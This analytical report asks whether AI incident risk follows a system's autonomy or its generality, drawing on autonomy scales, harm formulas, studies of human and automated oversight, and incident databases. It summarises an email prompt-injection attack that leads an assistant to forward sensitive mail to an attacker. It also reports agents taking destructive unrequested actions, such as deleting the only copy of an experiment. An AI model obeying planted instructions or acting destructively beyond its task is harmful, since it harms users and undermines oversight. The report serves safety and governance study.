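# Does AI incident risk track a system's autonomy or its generality?

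## What autonomy, generality and incident risk mean

AI systems differ in their autonomy, which is how much they do without supervision, and in their generality, which is how many kinds of work they can do. A share-trading program has high autonomy and low generality, because it may send thousands of orders before anyone looks at one of them but can only trade. A chatbot has low autonomy and high generality. It can draft a contract, explain a rash or translate a poem, but a person normally reads the answer and decides what to do with it. Which of these properties better predicts how often AI systems cause harm, and how bad the harm is?

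Regulators have too few inspectors to check every AI system, and if they focus on the wrong property, they will inspect harmless systems and miss harmful ones. If harm follows autonomy, inspectors should visit the firms that deploy AI and ask what a system may do without prior approval and who could stop it. The same model might then need close attention in one company and hardly any in another. If harm follows generality, inspectors should focus on developers, because every product that firms build on a broad model can inherit its breadth.

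Researchers often study narrow autonomous machines and general software agents separately. In *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, Raji and Bashir (2026) reviewed the literature on governing AI agents (systems with tools that let them take actions, such as running code or sending messages). They excluded 552 papers on vehicles, drones and other physical devices because they judged that such devices need different governance. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it leaves the two kinds of system in separate literatures, each with its own way of measuring autonomy.

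### Scales of autonomy

Autonomy is the extent to which a system's actions take effect without a person approving them or being able to stop them. Three common terms describe the main levels. With a human in the loop, a person approves each consequential action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, nobody reviews the action or can stop it in time.

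The most familiar autonomy scale is the one for vehicles. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering body SAE International, defines six levels. At Level 0 the human does all the driving. Level 1 automates a single function, such as cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead. At Level 2 the car combines several automated functions, but the driver must stay engaged. At Level 3 the car drives itself under certain conditions while the driver stands ready to take over. A Level 4 car needs no driver within set conditions, and a Level 5 car needs none anywhere.

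Under the SAE standard, the level depends on the role the designers gave the driver, regardless of what the driver actually does. Someone who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still considered the driver of a car at Level 1, so a crash at that moment counts as a low-autonomy crash, although nobody was in a position to prevent it. The level also applies to the feature in use rather than the vehicle, so one car can change levels during a trip.

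The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, labels incidents after the fact, so its annotators record how the system operated at the time of the incident. The *CSETv1 Charts* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI harm, list three levels of autonomy, with Level 1 the most autonomous. At Level 1, the system operates with no simultaneous human oversight. At Level 2, a person actively observes the system and can override it in real time. At Level 3, the system only makes suggestions, and a person chooses whether to proceed.

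The OECD (2022), an intergovernmental body that advises mostly wealthy countries on policy, splits the bottom of that scale in two. Under "no-action autonomy", the system cannot act on its output, and people choose whether to use it. Under "low-action autonomy", the system acts only if a person agrees. A medium-autonomy system acts unless a person vetoes, and a high-autonomy system acts without human involvement. The step from low to medium autonomy is the important one, because the system then goes ahead when its supervisor is away instead of doing nothing.

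Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapted the SAE levels to AI agents in general. At A.0, the system depends entirely on the person or people directing it. It handles a single automated task at A.1, a range of tasks at A.2, most tasks at A.3, all tasks in certain circumstances at A.4, and all tasks without oversight at A.5.

Under this wording, a system can rate as more autonomous by doing more tasks as well as by having less supervision. The "tasks" may be meant as parts of one job, as steering and braking are parts of driving, but the wording leaves this unclear. Anyone who rated systems this way could find that autonomy correlates with generality simply because both scales count tasks. The OECD and CSET scales avoid this problem because they refer only to what the human does.

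The four scales line up only roughly:

| What the person does | OECD | CSET, in the AI Incident Database | SAE | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts; the system at most advises | No-action | Level 3 | Level 0 | A.0 |
| Approves each action | Low | Level 3 | No equivalent | No clear equivalent |
| Watches and can step in | Medium | Level 2 | Levels 1 and 2 | A.1 and A.2 |
| Stands by for some decisions | Medium or high | Level 2 or 1 | Level 3 | A.3 |
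| Need not watch | High | Level 1 | Levels 4 and 5 | A.4 and A.5 |

People also disagree about how autonomous a given system is. In 2021 the OECD asked volunteers to classify real systems, and 151 of them completed the form for one of seven examples. Average agreement on the system's level of autonomy, a question with three possible answers, was 56%. Agreement was high only for AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go, and low for a credit-scoring system and a shopping recommender. Specialists also differ. The OECD's own worked example rates AlphaGo Zero as highly autonomous, whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give its predecessor AlphaGo a middling A.3, partly because people have to start and end the games. Such inconsistent labels tend to weaken any statistical link between autonomy and harm, so a study may find autonomy a poor predictor mainly because its coders disagreed.

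### What a model could handle and what a deployment allows

Autonomy is a property of a deployment. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) describe an imaginary agent that a developer could set at any of five levels of autonomy without changing its model, its tools, its working environment or the user's request. At the lowest level, the user operates the agent and approves what it proposes, and at the highest, the user can only observe. They add that a weak agent can run alone safely enough on a simple, well-defined job, so high autonomy doesn't necessarily mean high ability.

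*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) rates two systems at the oil company ExxonMobil, once for what each could technically do and once for what the company permits. Both are permitted to do less than they could. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. It could plan and carry out the whole job from a stated goal, but a supervisor approves consequential steps because a bad repair can corrupt other data downstream. The second helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out multi-step tasks under supervision, but the company only lets it advise because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is in the well.

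Firms may sensibly grant autonomy mainly where mistakes are minor or easy to reverse. If they do, incident data will make autonomous deployments look safer than autonomy really is. Statisticians call this confounding, a misleading association between two things that arises because a third is linked to both. In this case, the stakes of the job are linked to both autonomy and incident risk.

The permission can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asks for approval before each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that many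 had moved from in the loop to on the loop rather than stopped monitoring it.

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Part of its evidence is that the longest stretches of unbroken work grew smoothly, from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months, with no jumps when new models came out. This pattern is consistent with the conclusion, but, as Anthropic acknowledges, it could also reflect a change in who was using the product and for what. Run length also does not measure how often the longer runs went wrong.

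### Generality, capability and training compute

Generality is the range of different tasks and settings in which a system performs competently. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade it from G.0, no ability in any domain, to G.5, the whole range of human cognitive tasks. A G.1 system masters one task, such as a single game, but cannot apply the skill even to a closely related task. A G.2 system can handle a family of similar tasks, a G.3 system can handle several domains that require different abilities, and a G.4 system can handle most human cognitive domains.

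Capability, unlike generality, is how well a system performs a given task. AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go but could do nothing else, so it was extremely capable and hardly general at all. Early chatbots could do many things passably but few expertly. The two ideas are still related, because "competently" implies a minimum standard, and lowering that standard makes the same system count as more general. Researchers also blur the two. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate agents, lists under generality a scale that runs from the level of an unskilled human to outperforming everyone. That scale measures depth of skill more than breadth.

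A model and the product built on it can also differ in breadth. The OECD calls GPT-3, an early large language model, a general-purpose system, but says that a creative-writing tool built on it needs different treatment from one that gives medical advice. A firm that restricts a broad model to questions about parcel deliveries has deployed a fairly narrow product, although it is less narrow if customers can get it to do other tasks.

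Breadth and skill are both hard to measure, so regulators have turned to training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that compute is easy to quantify and detect, and that only a few companies make the chips. A draft of the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models used compute as a proxy for both generality and capability, according to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

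Training compute is an unreliable proxy for generality. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 10²³ operations as an indicative mark for a general-purpose model that generates text, images or video, but says that a model above the mark may lack generality and one below it may be quite general. The law firm Freshfields gives speech transcription and image upscaling as examples of narrow tasks whose models can exceed the mark.

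Compute becomes a less reliable measure of capability over time. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. At those rates, a result that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take between 1.7 × 10²³ and 3.3 × 10²⁴ a year from now. Developers can also raise performance after the main training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists letting a model compute for longer when it answers, fine-tuning it (further training that typically takes less than 1% of the original compute), and distillation, which passes a large model's abilities to a smaller one. Compute also doesn't indicate autonomy, because the same trained model can run at any level of supervision.

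### Exposure, incident rate and severity

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system contributes to harm or, in some databases, nearly does. CSET's test for harm has four parts: an entity, a harm event or harm issue it experienced, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and that system's behaviour. CSET's annotators found that some entries in the AI Incident Database fail this test.

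Counting incidents is not the same as measuring risk. The expected harm from a system over a year is the product of three quantities:

expected harm = exposure × incident rate × severity

Exposure is the amount of use over which incidents could have happened, such as miles driven or actions taken. The incident rate is incidents divided by exposure. Severity is how much harm an incident does, given that it happens. Some invented figures show how the three can pull apart:

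| System | Actions a year | Incidents per million actions | Average harm per incident | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 50 | $200 | $10,000 |
| B | 1 million | 2 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| A, after growth | 20 million | 50 | $200 | $200,000 |

System A goes wrong 25 times as often as system B, but B does ten times as much damage in total. Then A becomes popular and its total damage overtakes B's, although neither system has become more or less safe. A ranking based only on the number of incidents would rate A worse both before and after this change. Asking which property predicts risk therefore combines several questions, because autonomy could matter more for severity and generality more for exposure, or the reverse.

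Systems with the same average cost per incident can also have very different worst cases. B's $50,000 average might mean that every incident costs $50,000, or that one in a thousand costs $50 million and the rest cost almost nothing. At two incidents a year, a $50 million loss would occur about once in 500 years, so a decade without one would be weak evidence that the risk is absent.

Metrics for agents often leave out exposure. Lassiter and Bent describe one that multiplies the probability of a violation by its expected severity to give a risk per task. It weights severity at 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high, so a disaster can count for no more than four low-severity violations. That may be adequate for comparing office assistants, but it rules out any finding that rare, enormous harms account for most of the risk.

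### Systems that can separate the two properties

Crossing autonomy with generality gives four kinds of system:

| | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | A risk score that a judge reads before deciding | A program that trades shares by itself |
| **General** | A chatbot that answers questions | A coding agent that edits and runs software |

Coding agents have more autonomy and more generality than the risk scores judges use, so if the agents did more harm, nobody could tell which property was responsible. Comparing the trading program with the chatbot is more informative. The trading program is high in autonomy and low in generality, and the chatbot is the reverse, so the two hypotheses give opposite predictions about which is riskier. Each can also be compared with the risk score, which differs from the trading program mainly in autonomy and from the chatbot mainly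 in generality.

Some real products fall into these off-diagonal cells. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate a Waymo self-driving car at A.4 for autonomy and G.2 for generality, and ChatGPT-3.5 at A.2 and G.3. They rate Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, a forerunner of today's agents, at A.3 and G.3. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and they say the field still lacks agreed ways to measure either property.

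The chatbot's cell is the most open to dispute. In slides on its framework, the OECD (2022) classed GPT-3 as low in autonomy because a person has to act to use the text. That reasoning works for a draft email, which does nothing until someone sends it, but less well when reading the text causes the harm. If a reply deepens a user's distress, for example, no one else approved it before the user saw it. How coders classify such cases could move many incidents from one column to the other.

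Systems in the same cell of the table can also differ enormously in what they are able to affect. For example, a trading program with a limit of $1,000 shares a cell with one that has access to a firm's entire capital. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give agents two more dimensions: goal complexity, meaning how intricate an objective the agent can pursue, and efficacy, which combines how much an agent can change its surroundings with how consequential those surroundings are. AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools are both rated A.3 for autonomy, but AlphaGo's efficacy is E.1, because it can change only a game of Go, while Claude's is E.3. Anthropic's researchers also found that a more autonomous action can be less risky. They had Claude score nearly a million agent actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk, where risk meant how bad the consequences of an error would be. Sending meeting reminders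 averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 2.9 and 4.8. The scores are a model's estimates, and some of the actions may have been simulated, but the ordering is hard to dispute. A comparison of autonomy with generality therefore has to account for authority as well, meaning what a system has permission and the technical means to change.

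## How each property can cause harm

### Autonomy and unchecked actions

When a person approves each action, a harmful mistake has to get past both the system and the reviewer. When nobody approves, the mistake takes effect at once. Suppose a system takes n actions in a job, each action has a chance p of being a harmful error, and a check catches a share d of those errors. An error then gets through on any one action with probability p(1 − d), and the chance that at least one gets through during the job is

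1 − (1 − p(1 − d))^n

An agent that makes one harmful error per thousand actions has about an 18% chance of making at least one during a 200-action job. If a reviewer catches 90% of the errors, the chance that at least one goes uncaught is about 2%.

Autonomy also tends to raise n. Few people will approve 2,000 actions one by one, but an agent that needs no approval can easily take that many.

| | 200 actions | 2,000 actions |
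|---|---|---|
| Check catches 90% of errors | 2% | 18% |
| No check | 18% | 86% |

Speed matters too, because a person who is only watching needs time to step in. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists four factors that determine whether people can intervene in time: the delay between the system's output and its effect, how visible the system's state is, how much attention the operators pay, and whether they can fix a problem once they see it. If a program's orders take effect in milliseconds, even an attentive person has almost no chance of stopping a bad one.

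The formula is exact only if errors are independent, but an error by an agent makes its next step more likely to be wrong. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. Where they had labels for every step, a wrong step made the next one roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. Errors therefore cluster in fewer runs, so if p is the average share of wrong steps, the formula overstates how many runs contain an error and understates how badly those runs go.

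After a first mistake, the agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake. Solving the task doesn't undo the damage. The benchmark scored one run as a success even though the agent had run out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed runs and found that in 72% of them, the log contained evidence against the error that a check could have found before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on the evidence. The study relied on a language model to annotate the runs. Its sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often such a check would raise false alarms on successful runs.

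### Generality and untested uses

A developer can test a narrow system on the job it will do. Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that a task-specific system has an obvious target to measure, a limited range of inputs, and held-out data with known answers. A general-purpose model has no single target and accepts almost any input, so evaluators test broad abilities such as reasoning and hope the results carry over to real work.

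The more tasks a system performs, the harder it is to test. If a system passes 3,000 trials of one task without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 attempts. If the tester spreads the same 3,000 trials over 100 unrelated tasks, each task gets 30, and 30 passes rule out only failure rates above about 10%. The difference is smaller when tasks draw on the same skills, because a pass on one is then evidence about the others. But Wang, Barocas and colleagues consider the link between benchmark scores and real tasks "often quite tenuous". *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) makes the same point, reporting that in a 2025 study by Rein, code written by general models often passed its automated tests but was still unfit for use.

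Poor testing raises risk indirectly. It leaves p unknown for many of the tasks the system will do, so tasks with a high p are more likely to remain when the system is deployed.

People can also misuse a general system in more ways than a narrow one. Anthropic describes people using agents for everything "from email triage to cyber espionage". According to Claw Times (2026), a summary of incidents by the security organisation OWASP includes attackers who used Claude to help break into Mexican government agencies, exposing about 150 GB of tax and voter data. Requiring human approval doesn't prevent such misuse, because the attacker is the one approving each step. Generality can therefore enable harmful misuse even when autonomy is low. People can misuse narrow tools too, such as by using a voice cloner for fraud, but each tool suits fewer crimes.

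Generality also widens the range of possible accidents. Wang, Barocas and colleagues point out that one model can screen job applicants, write children's stories, draft legal documents and write code. The possible harms are, respectively, discrimination, unsuitable material, invented facts or leaked client secrets, and security holes. But a wider range of harms doesn't imply a higher incident rate. If each use goes wrong equally often, adding uses increases exposure and variety without changing the rate per use.

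Finally, many products may rely on one model and fail together. If 100 firms' systems each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day, and the failures are independent, about one firm has a failure each day on average. If all 100 systems rely on the same model, and it is the only source of failure, every firm fails at once on about one day in 100 and none fails on the other days. The average number of failures is the same, but simultaneous failures are much harder to cope with.

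*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) with the formal version of this argument. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would, because everyone who uses it makes the same errors. Raghavan has since become more doubtful. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) question whether using one algorithm everywhere makes the same people more likely to be rejected everywhere. They also argue that combining several algorithms into one system can work at least as well as using them separately. Their argument concerns decisions such as hiring and lending, and applies less clearly to a software fault that hits thousands of products on the same day.

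Narrow systems can cause shared failures too, since every lender in a country could use the same credit score, but a single fault in a general system can affect hospitals, banks and law firms together. Generality can also weaken automated checks. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that the errors of different models become more correlated as the models improve, so a model that reviews another's work may miss the mistakes the other tends to make, which lowers d in the formula.

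### Authority and the size of a loss

How much harm an error can cause depends on what the system can access. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that runs all day without supervision but can use only a calculator, so it has high autonomy and little authority. An agent that has many powerful tools but asks for approval before using them has high authority and little autonomy.

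A system can have technical access without full permission to use it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that can read posts on a social media site but lacks permission to publish any.

Adding authority to the model gives the expected harm from one job:

expected harm = n × p(1 − d) × average of min(x, A)

Here x is the harm an uncaught error would cause if nothing limited it, A is the most harm one error can cause given the system's authority, and min(x, A) is the smaller of the two. The three factors are exposure, incident rate and severity, as before. Autonomy affects n and d, generality affects p and the range of x, and authority sets A.

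In the 200-action job with no check, the average number of uncaught errors is 0.2. If a spending limit caps each loss at $1,000, the expected harm is at most $200. If each error could instead lose up to $1 million, the expected harm could reach $200,000, and a reviewer who catches 90% of errors would reduce that only to $20,000. In this example, the maximum expected harm is 100 times lower with the spending limit than with the reviewer.

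OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* separates the same factors in a guide for software developers. It describes an assistant that summarises a user's email. An attacker sends a message with hidden instructions that make the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. OWASP offers three ways to prevent this: using a tool that can only read mail, logging in with read-only access, or making the user press "send" on every message. The first two reduce the assistant's authority and the third reduces its autonomy, but all three leave the model just as general.

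Security practitioners now rank this kind of problem third among threats to language-model applications, up from sixth, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). The ranking reflects professional concern more than incident counts. Prompt injection, the trick in the email example, ranks first but would not make the top ten on recorded incidents alone.

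The cap A is hard to estimate. Williams and Yampolskiy suggest imagining that a hostile person has taken control of the component and asking how much damage they could do. For a program that controls cooling at a nuclear plant, the damage could be a lost day of production if the backup works, or harm to millions if the backup and the containment both fail.

Permissions can also combine to allow more than their designers intended. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) argues that giving each agent only the permissions its task requires isn't enough, because agents can combine permissions across systems and approve one another's actions. Limiting the size of each error doesn't limit the total loss either, so an agent that repeats a $1,000 mistake 500 times still loses $500,000.

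Cutting an agent's authority also has drawbacks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a company's account of using agents internally for a year. Broad permissions let small mistakes have large consequences, but very narrow ones left agents working from incomplete information, which could raise p. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that developers cannot always confine an agent to a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what it can affect, because some jobs require it to act directly in the world.

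### Accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems

The harms described so far each come from a single wrong action, but the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that the worst accidents often have no such cause. In his account, a system is prone to accidents when its parts interact in ways that operators can't follow (complexity) and trouble in one part spreads before anyone can stop it (tight coupling). *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies this tradition to AI and stresses that accidents can happen even when every component works as intended.

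Two online booksellers might each use a program that sets prices based on the other's. If one always charges 1% less than its rival and the other always charges 25% more, the price rises by about 24% every round, and a $20 book costs more than $1,400 after 20 rounds. This happens even though each program does what its owner wanted and no single action is faulty.

Autonomy corresponds fairly well to tight coupling. A human approval step adds slack, and a person approving each price would probably have stopped at $50. Generality corresponds less neatly to complexity. A general agent can combine tools and tasks in ways its developers never considered, but both pricing programs were narrow, and the complexity came from their interaction. If Perrow is right, autonomy should be most dangerous in complex surroundings, whether the complexity comes from a general model or a crowded market.

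Perrow thought such accidents inevitable. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a rival school, high reliability theory, which studies organisations that run hazardous systems for long periods without major accidents. They also cite an attempt by Shrivastava and colleagues to reconcile the two, in which an accident may be certain in the long run but so rare that the system is retired before it happens. Perrow's theory can therefore help identify where accidents might occur, but not how often. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that anyone who applies the theory to a particular AI deployment has to show which interactions would cause the trouble.

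### Why autonomy and generality rise together

People give more autonomy to systems that make fewer mistakes, and the language models that make fewer mistakes on many tasks are usually the more capable general ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) explains why small improvements in accuracy let a model complete much longer tasks. If a model succeeds at each step with probability p and never corrects itself, it completes t steps without a mistake with probability p^t. At 99% accuracy per step, the model has an even chance of completing about 69 steps. At 99.9% the figure is about 693, so a gain of less than one percentage point makes it reasonable to assign jobs ten times as long.

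Longer unchecked jobs can hide an improvement in safety. Suppose a new model makes a tenth as many harmful errors per action, and users respond by giving it unchecked jobs of 2,000 actions instead of 200. The chance of an uncaught error per job is still 18%.

Users can also become too confident. With p = 0.001 and no check, a 200-action job has an 82% chance of finishing without a harmful error, so most people who stop checking will see nothing go wrong at first. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) is named after this kind of drift, in which an unsafe practice comes to seem normal because it has not yet led to disaster.

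Product design can also increase autonomy. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that an automated check would replace step-by-step human approval by default on several plans. The company said this made models such as Claude Opus 5 more practical to leave running for hours. If incidents rose after a change like this, comparing one year with the next couldn't separate the effects of the newer model and reduced human review.

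### Does ceding control raise the risk?

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the risk to people grows as they cede more control to an AI agent. The paper divides agents into five levels. At the lowest, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the next three levels, the model chooses between paths, then picks which tools to use, then decides whether to continue. At the highest, it writes and runs new code.

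The researchers collected descriptions of agents from research, surveys, case studies and news reports, and considered how higher levels of autonomy would affect 14 values. They found that risks to safety, security and privacy grow with autonomy. Inaccuracy and inconsistency start in the underlying model, and autonomy makes them worse because early errors cause later ones. For values such as efficiency and assistiveness, they found both benefits and risks. They conclude that people should build semi-autonomous agents but not fully autonomous ones. As a warning, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

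The missile case shows that a human check can be extremely valuable, but not how often such checks succeed. The 14 judgements are reasoned assessments and aren't based on incident rates. The five levels also mix autonomy with authority. For example, the paper describes the risk of an agent that could drain a user's bank account, which depends as much on access to the account as on lack of supervision. Some of the risk that Mitchell and colleagues attribute to autonomy may therefore come from authority.

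Their central claim still holds if everything else stays equal, because lowering d in the formula while holding p, n and A fixed always increases the expected harm. The best reply is that other things don't stay equal, because an autonomous system often replaces a person who also makes mistakes. Suppose a clerk working alone makes three harmful errors per thousand actions, and a system working alone makes one. Giving the job to the system cuts harm by two-thirds if the errors are equally severe.

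That defeats the view that people should keep doing the work themselves, but Mitchell and colleagues recommend using a system with a person in control. If a reviewer catches 90% of the system's errors, one error per ten thousand actions gets through instead of one per thousand. To argue against having a reviewer, defenders of autonomy have to show that the reviewer catches very few errors, introduces new ones, or takes the place of a better check.

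Anthropic has evidence that an automated check works better than human approval. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the automated check stopped 89%. With those values of d, about 16% of jobs in the 200-action example would have an uncaught error under human approval, compared with about 2% under the automated check. Adding human approval to the automated check would have helped little, because the testers stopped only six of the commands that the check let through.

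Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users mostly chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and shares of flagged sessions aren't incident rates. The evidence from testers has limits too, because they worked in a test environment with none of their own data at stake. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the findings because it sells the product, though it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

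The results nonetheless separate autonomy from risk, which Mitchell and colleagues treat as the same thing. Removing the person increases autonomy, but it increases risk only if fewer errors get caught as a result. The reply also depends on knowing how often the system errs. Riesen (2022) defended autonomous weapons that can reliably follow the laws of war, and *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) questions how anyone would validate their reliability. Error rates are easier to establish for a system with one job, so the case for removing the person is strongest when the system is narrow.

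### Predictions for real incident records

There are three hypotheses to test. Risk may follow autonomy, it may follow generality, or the two may interact, so that the combination is worse than their separate effects would suggest. They lead to different predictions for systems with similar authority:

| Comparison | Risk follows autonomy | Risk follows generality | The two interact |
|---|---|---|---|
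| Same model and job, less supervision | Incident rate rises | Little change | Rises mainly for general models |
| Same supervision, broader model | Little change | Incident rate rises | Rises mainly where nobody checks |
| Narrow system acting alone, against a general system that a person checks | Narrow system is worse | General system is worse | Both are much safer than a general system acting alone |
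| Vehicles with equal driving skill but different levels of automation | More crashes per mile at higher levels | Little difference, since they all only drive | Little difference |
| Language-model agents | Incidents cluster where users have turned off approval | Incidents cluster in untested uses and recur across products built on one model | Incidents cluster where agents do unfamiliar work without approval |

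An interaction can appear or disappear depending on how analysts measure it. Suppose a narrow system makes one harmful error per thousand actions, a general system makes three, and a check catches 90% of errors from either:

| Uncaught errors per thousand actions | Narrow | General | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a check | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Without a check | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

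The general system causes three times as many incidents as the narrow one in both rows, but generality adds ten times as many incidents without a check as it does with one. Multiplying p by (1 − d) is enough to produce this pattern. The extra incidents alone would therefore not establish that autonomy and generality make each other worse, because the ratio between the two systems would also have to rise.

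Severity should be tested separately. If autonomy matters most, losses should grow with the time a system runs before someone stops it. If generality matters most, a single fault should harm many organisations or several industries at once. If losses grow with the money, machinery or data a system can access, at every level of autonomy and generality, then the system's authority over those resources is the better predictor of severity.

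## What AI incident databases show

Researchers who study AI incidents mostly draw on three public collections and a fourth that relabels the entries in one of them. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, and its editors group reports about the same event into one numbered incident. They accept near misses and unproven allegations as well as confirmed harm. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to gather news stories and group those that seem to describe the same event. It also lists hazards, events that could plausibly have led to harm. Curators choose the entries in the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository, which also covers public controversies and automation in general.

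MIT's AI Incident Tracker takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database. A language model reads the database's reports and labels each incident by type of risk, cause and severity. Any event missing from the database is also missing from the tracker, so a pattern that appears in both comes from the same set of reports.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists questions about definitions that the field has not settled, including whether an event that could have done harm but didn't should count as an incident, and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many.

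The choice of collection also changes the sample. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) pooled the three original collections and merged duplicates, leaving 9,001 incidents since 2016. About two-thirds of them (6,129) came from the OECD monitor. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth et al., 2025) left the monitor out because software compiles it and its definition of an incident is broader.

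None of the collections requires a label for autonomy. CSET's annotators labeled autonomy in more than 200 entries in the AI Incident Database, but Hoffmann (2025) acknowledges in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a later CSET report, that they didn't pick those entries at random. A count of incidents by autonomy level in that sample would partly reflect which incidents CSET chose to study.

### What an incident count leaves out

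What enters AI incident databases depends mostly on what journalists choose to report. Hoffmann warns that the AI Incident Database contains too many events that grab attention or fit a current debate. Li and colleagues expect it to over-represent deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of real people) and under-represent unauthorised use of AI at work, which people hide. Harms that build up slowly often have no single event to report. Press coverage could also directly bias comparisons between more and less autonomous systems, for example if a minor crash makes national news only when the car has no driver.

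The databases also don't record how much people use each system. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading this omission can be. It estimates the number of conversations in which US users sought support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
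|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Share that were harmful | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

Database entries on the problem increased sixfold. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that total harm grew much less, because use tripled while newer models responded better, making each conversation safer. These estimates are rough, since they apply OpenAI's published figures to other companies' chatbots. After allowing for the uncertainty, the researchers put the probability that use rose while harm per conversation fell at only 59%.

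Incidents in the same example vary widely. Six of the 12 entries for 2025 concern individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three describe safety tests, and three are stories about large groups of users. Together the 12 entries represent between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, nearly all of them from two of the group stories. Counting entries gives each of those two stories the same weight as one person's death. Counting the OECD monitor's matches would instead overstate the number of individual cases. It returned 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and group stories.

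Severity scores could correct for some of this, but the most detailed ones come from a language model. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) describes a June 2026 version of the MIT tracker with 1,498 incidents. Each incident has 30 scores, covering ten kinds of harm with separate scores for direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the description.

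The MIT AI Risk Repository, which publishes the tracker, reports that the model's output matches expert consensus about as closely as two experts match each other, but it still advises readers to treat patterns in the data as indicative. The scores also only rank incidents. A "severe" harm is worse than a "moderate" one, but nobody has established how much worse, so an average score has no clear meaning.

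### Autonomy in the Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects incidents involving AI agents specifically and rates each agent's autonomy. Its compilers searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the general incident databases. They found 602 candidates and merged duplicates to leave 487 records. Each record must have a source that the compilers have retrieved and a quotation from it that supports the event.

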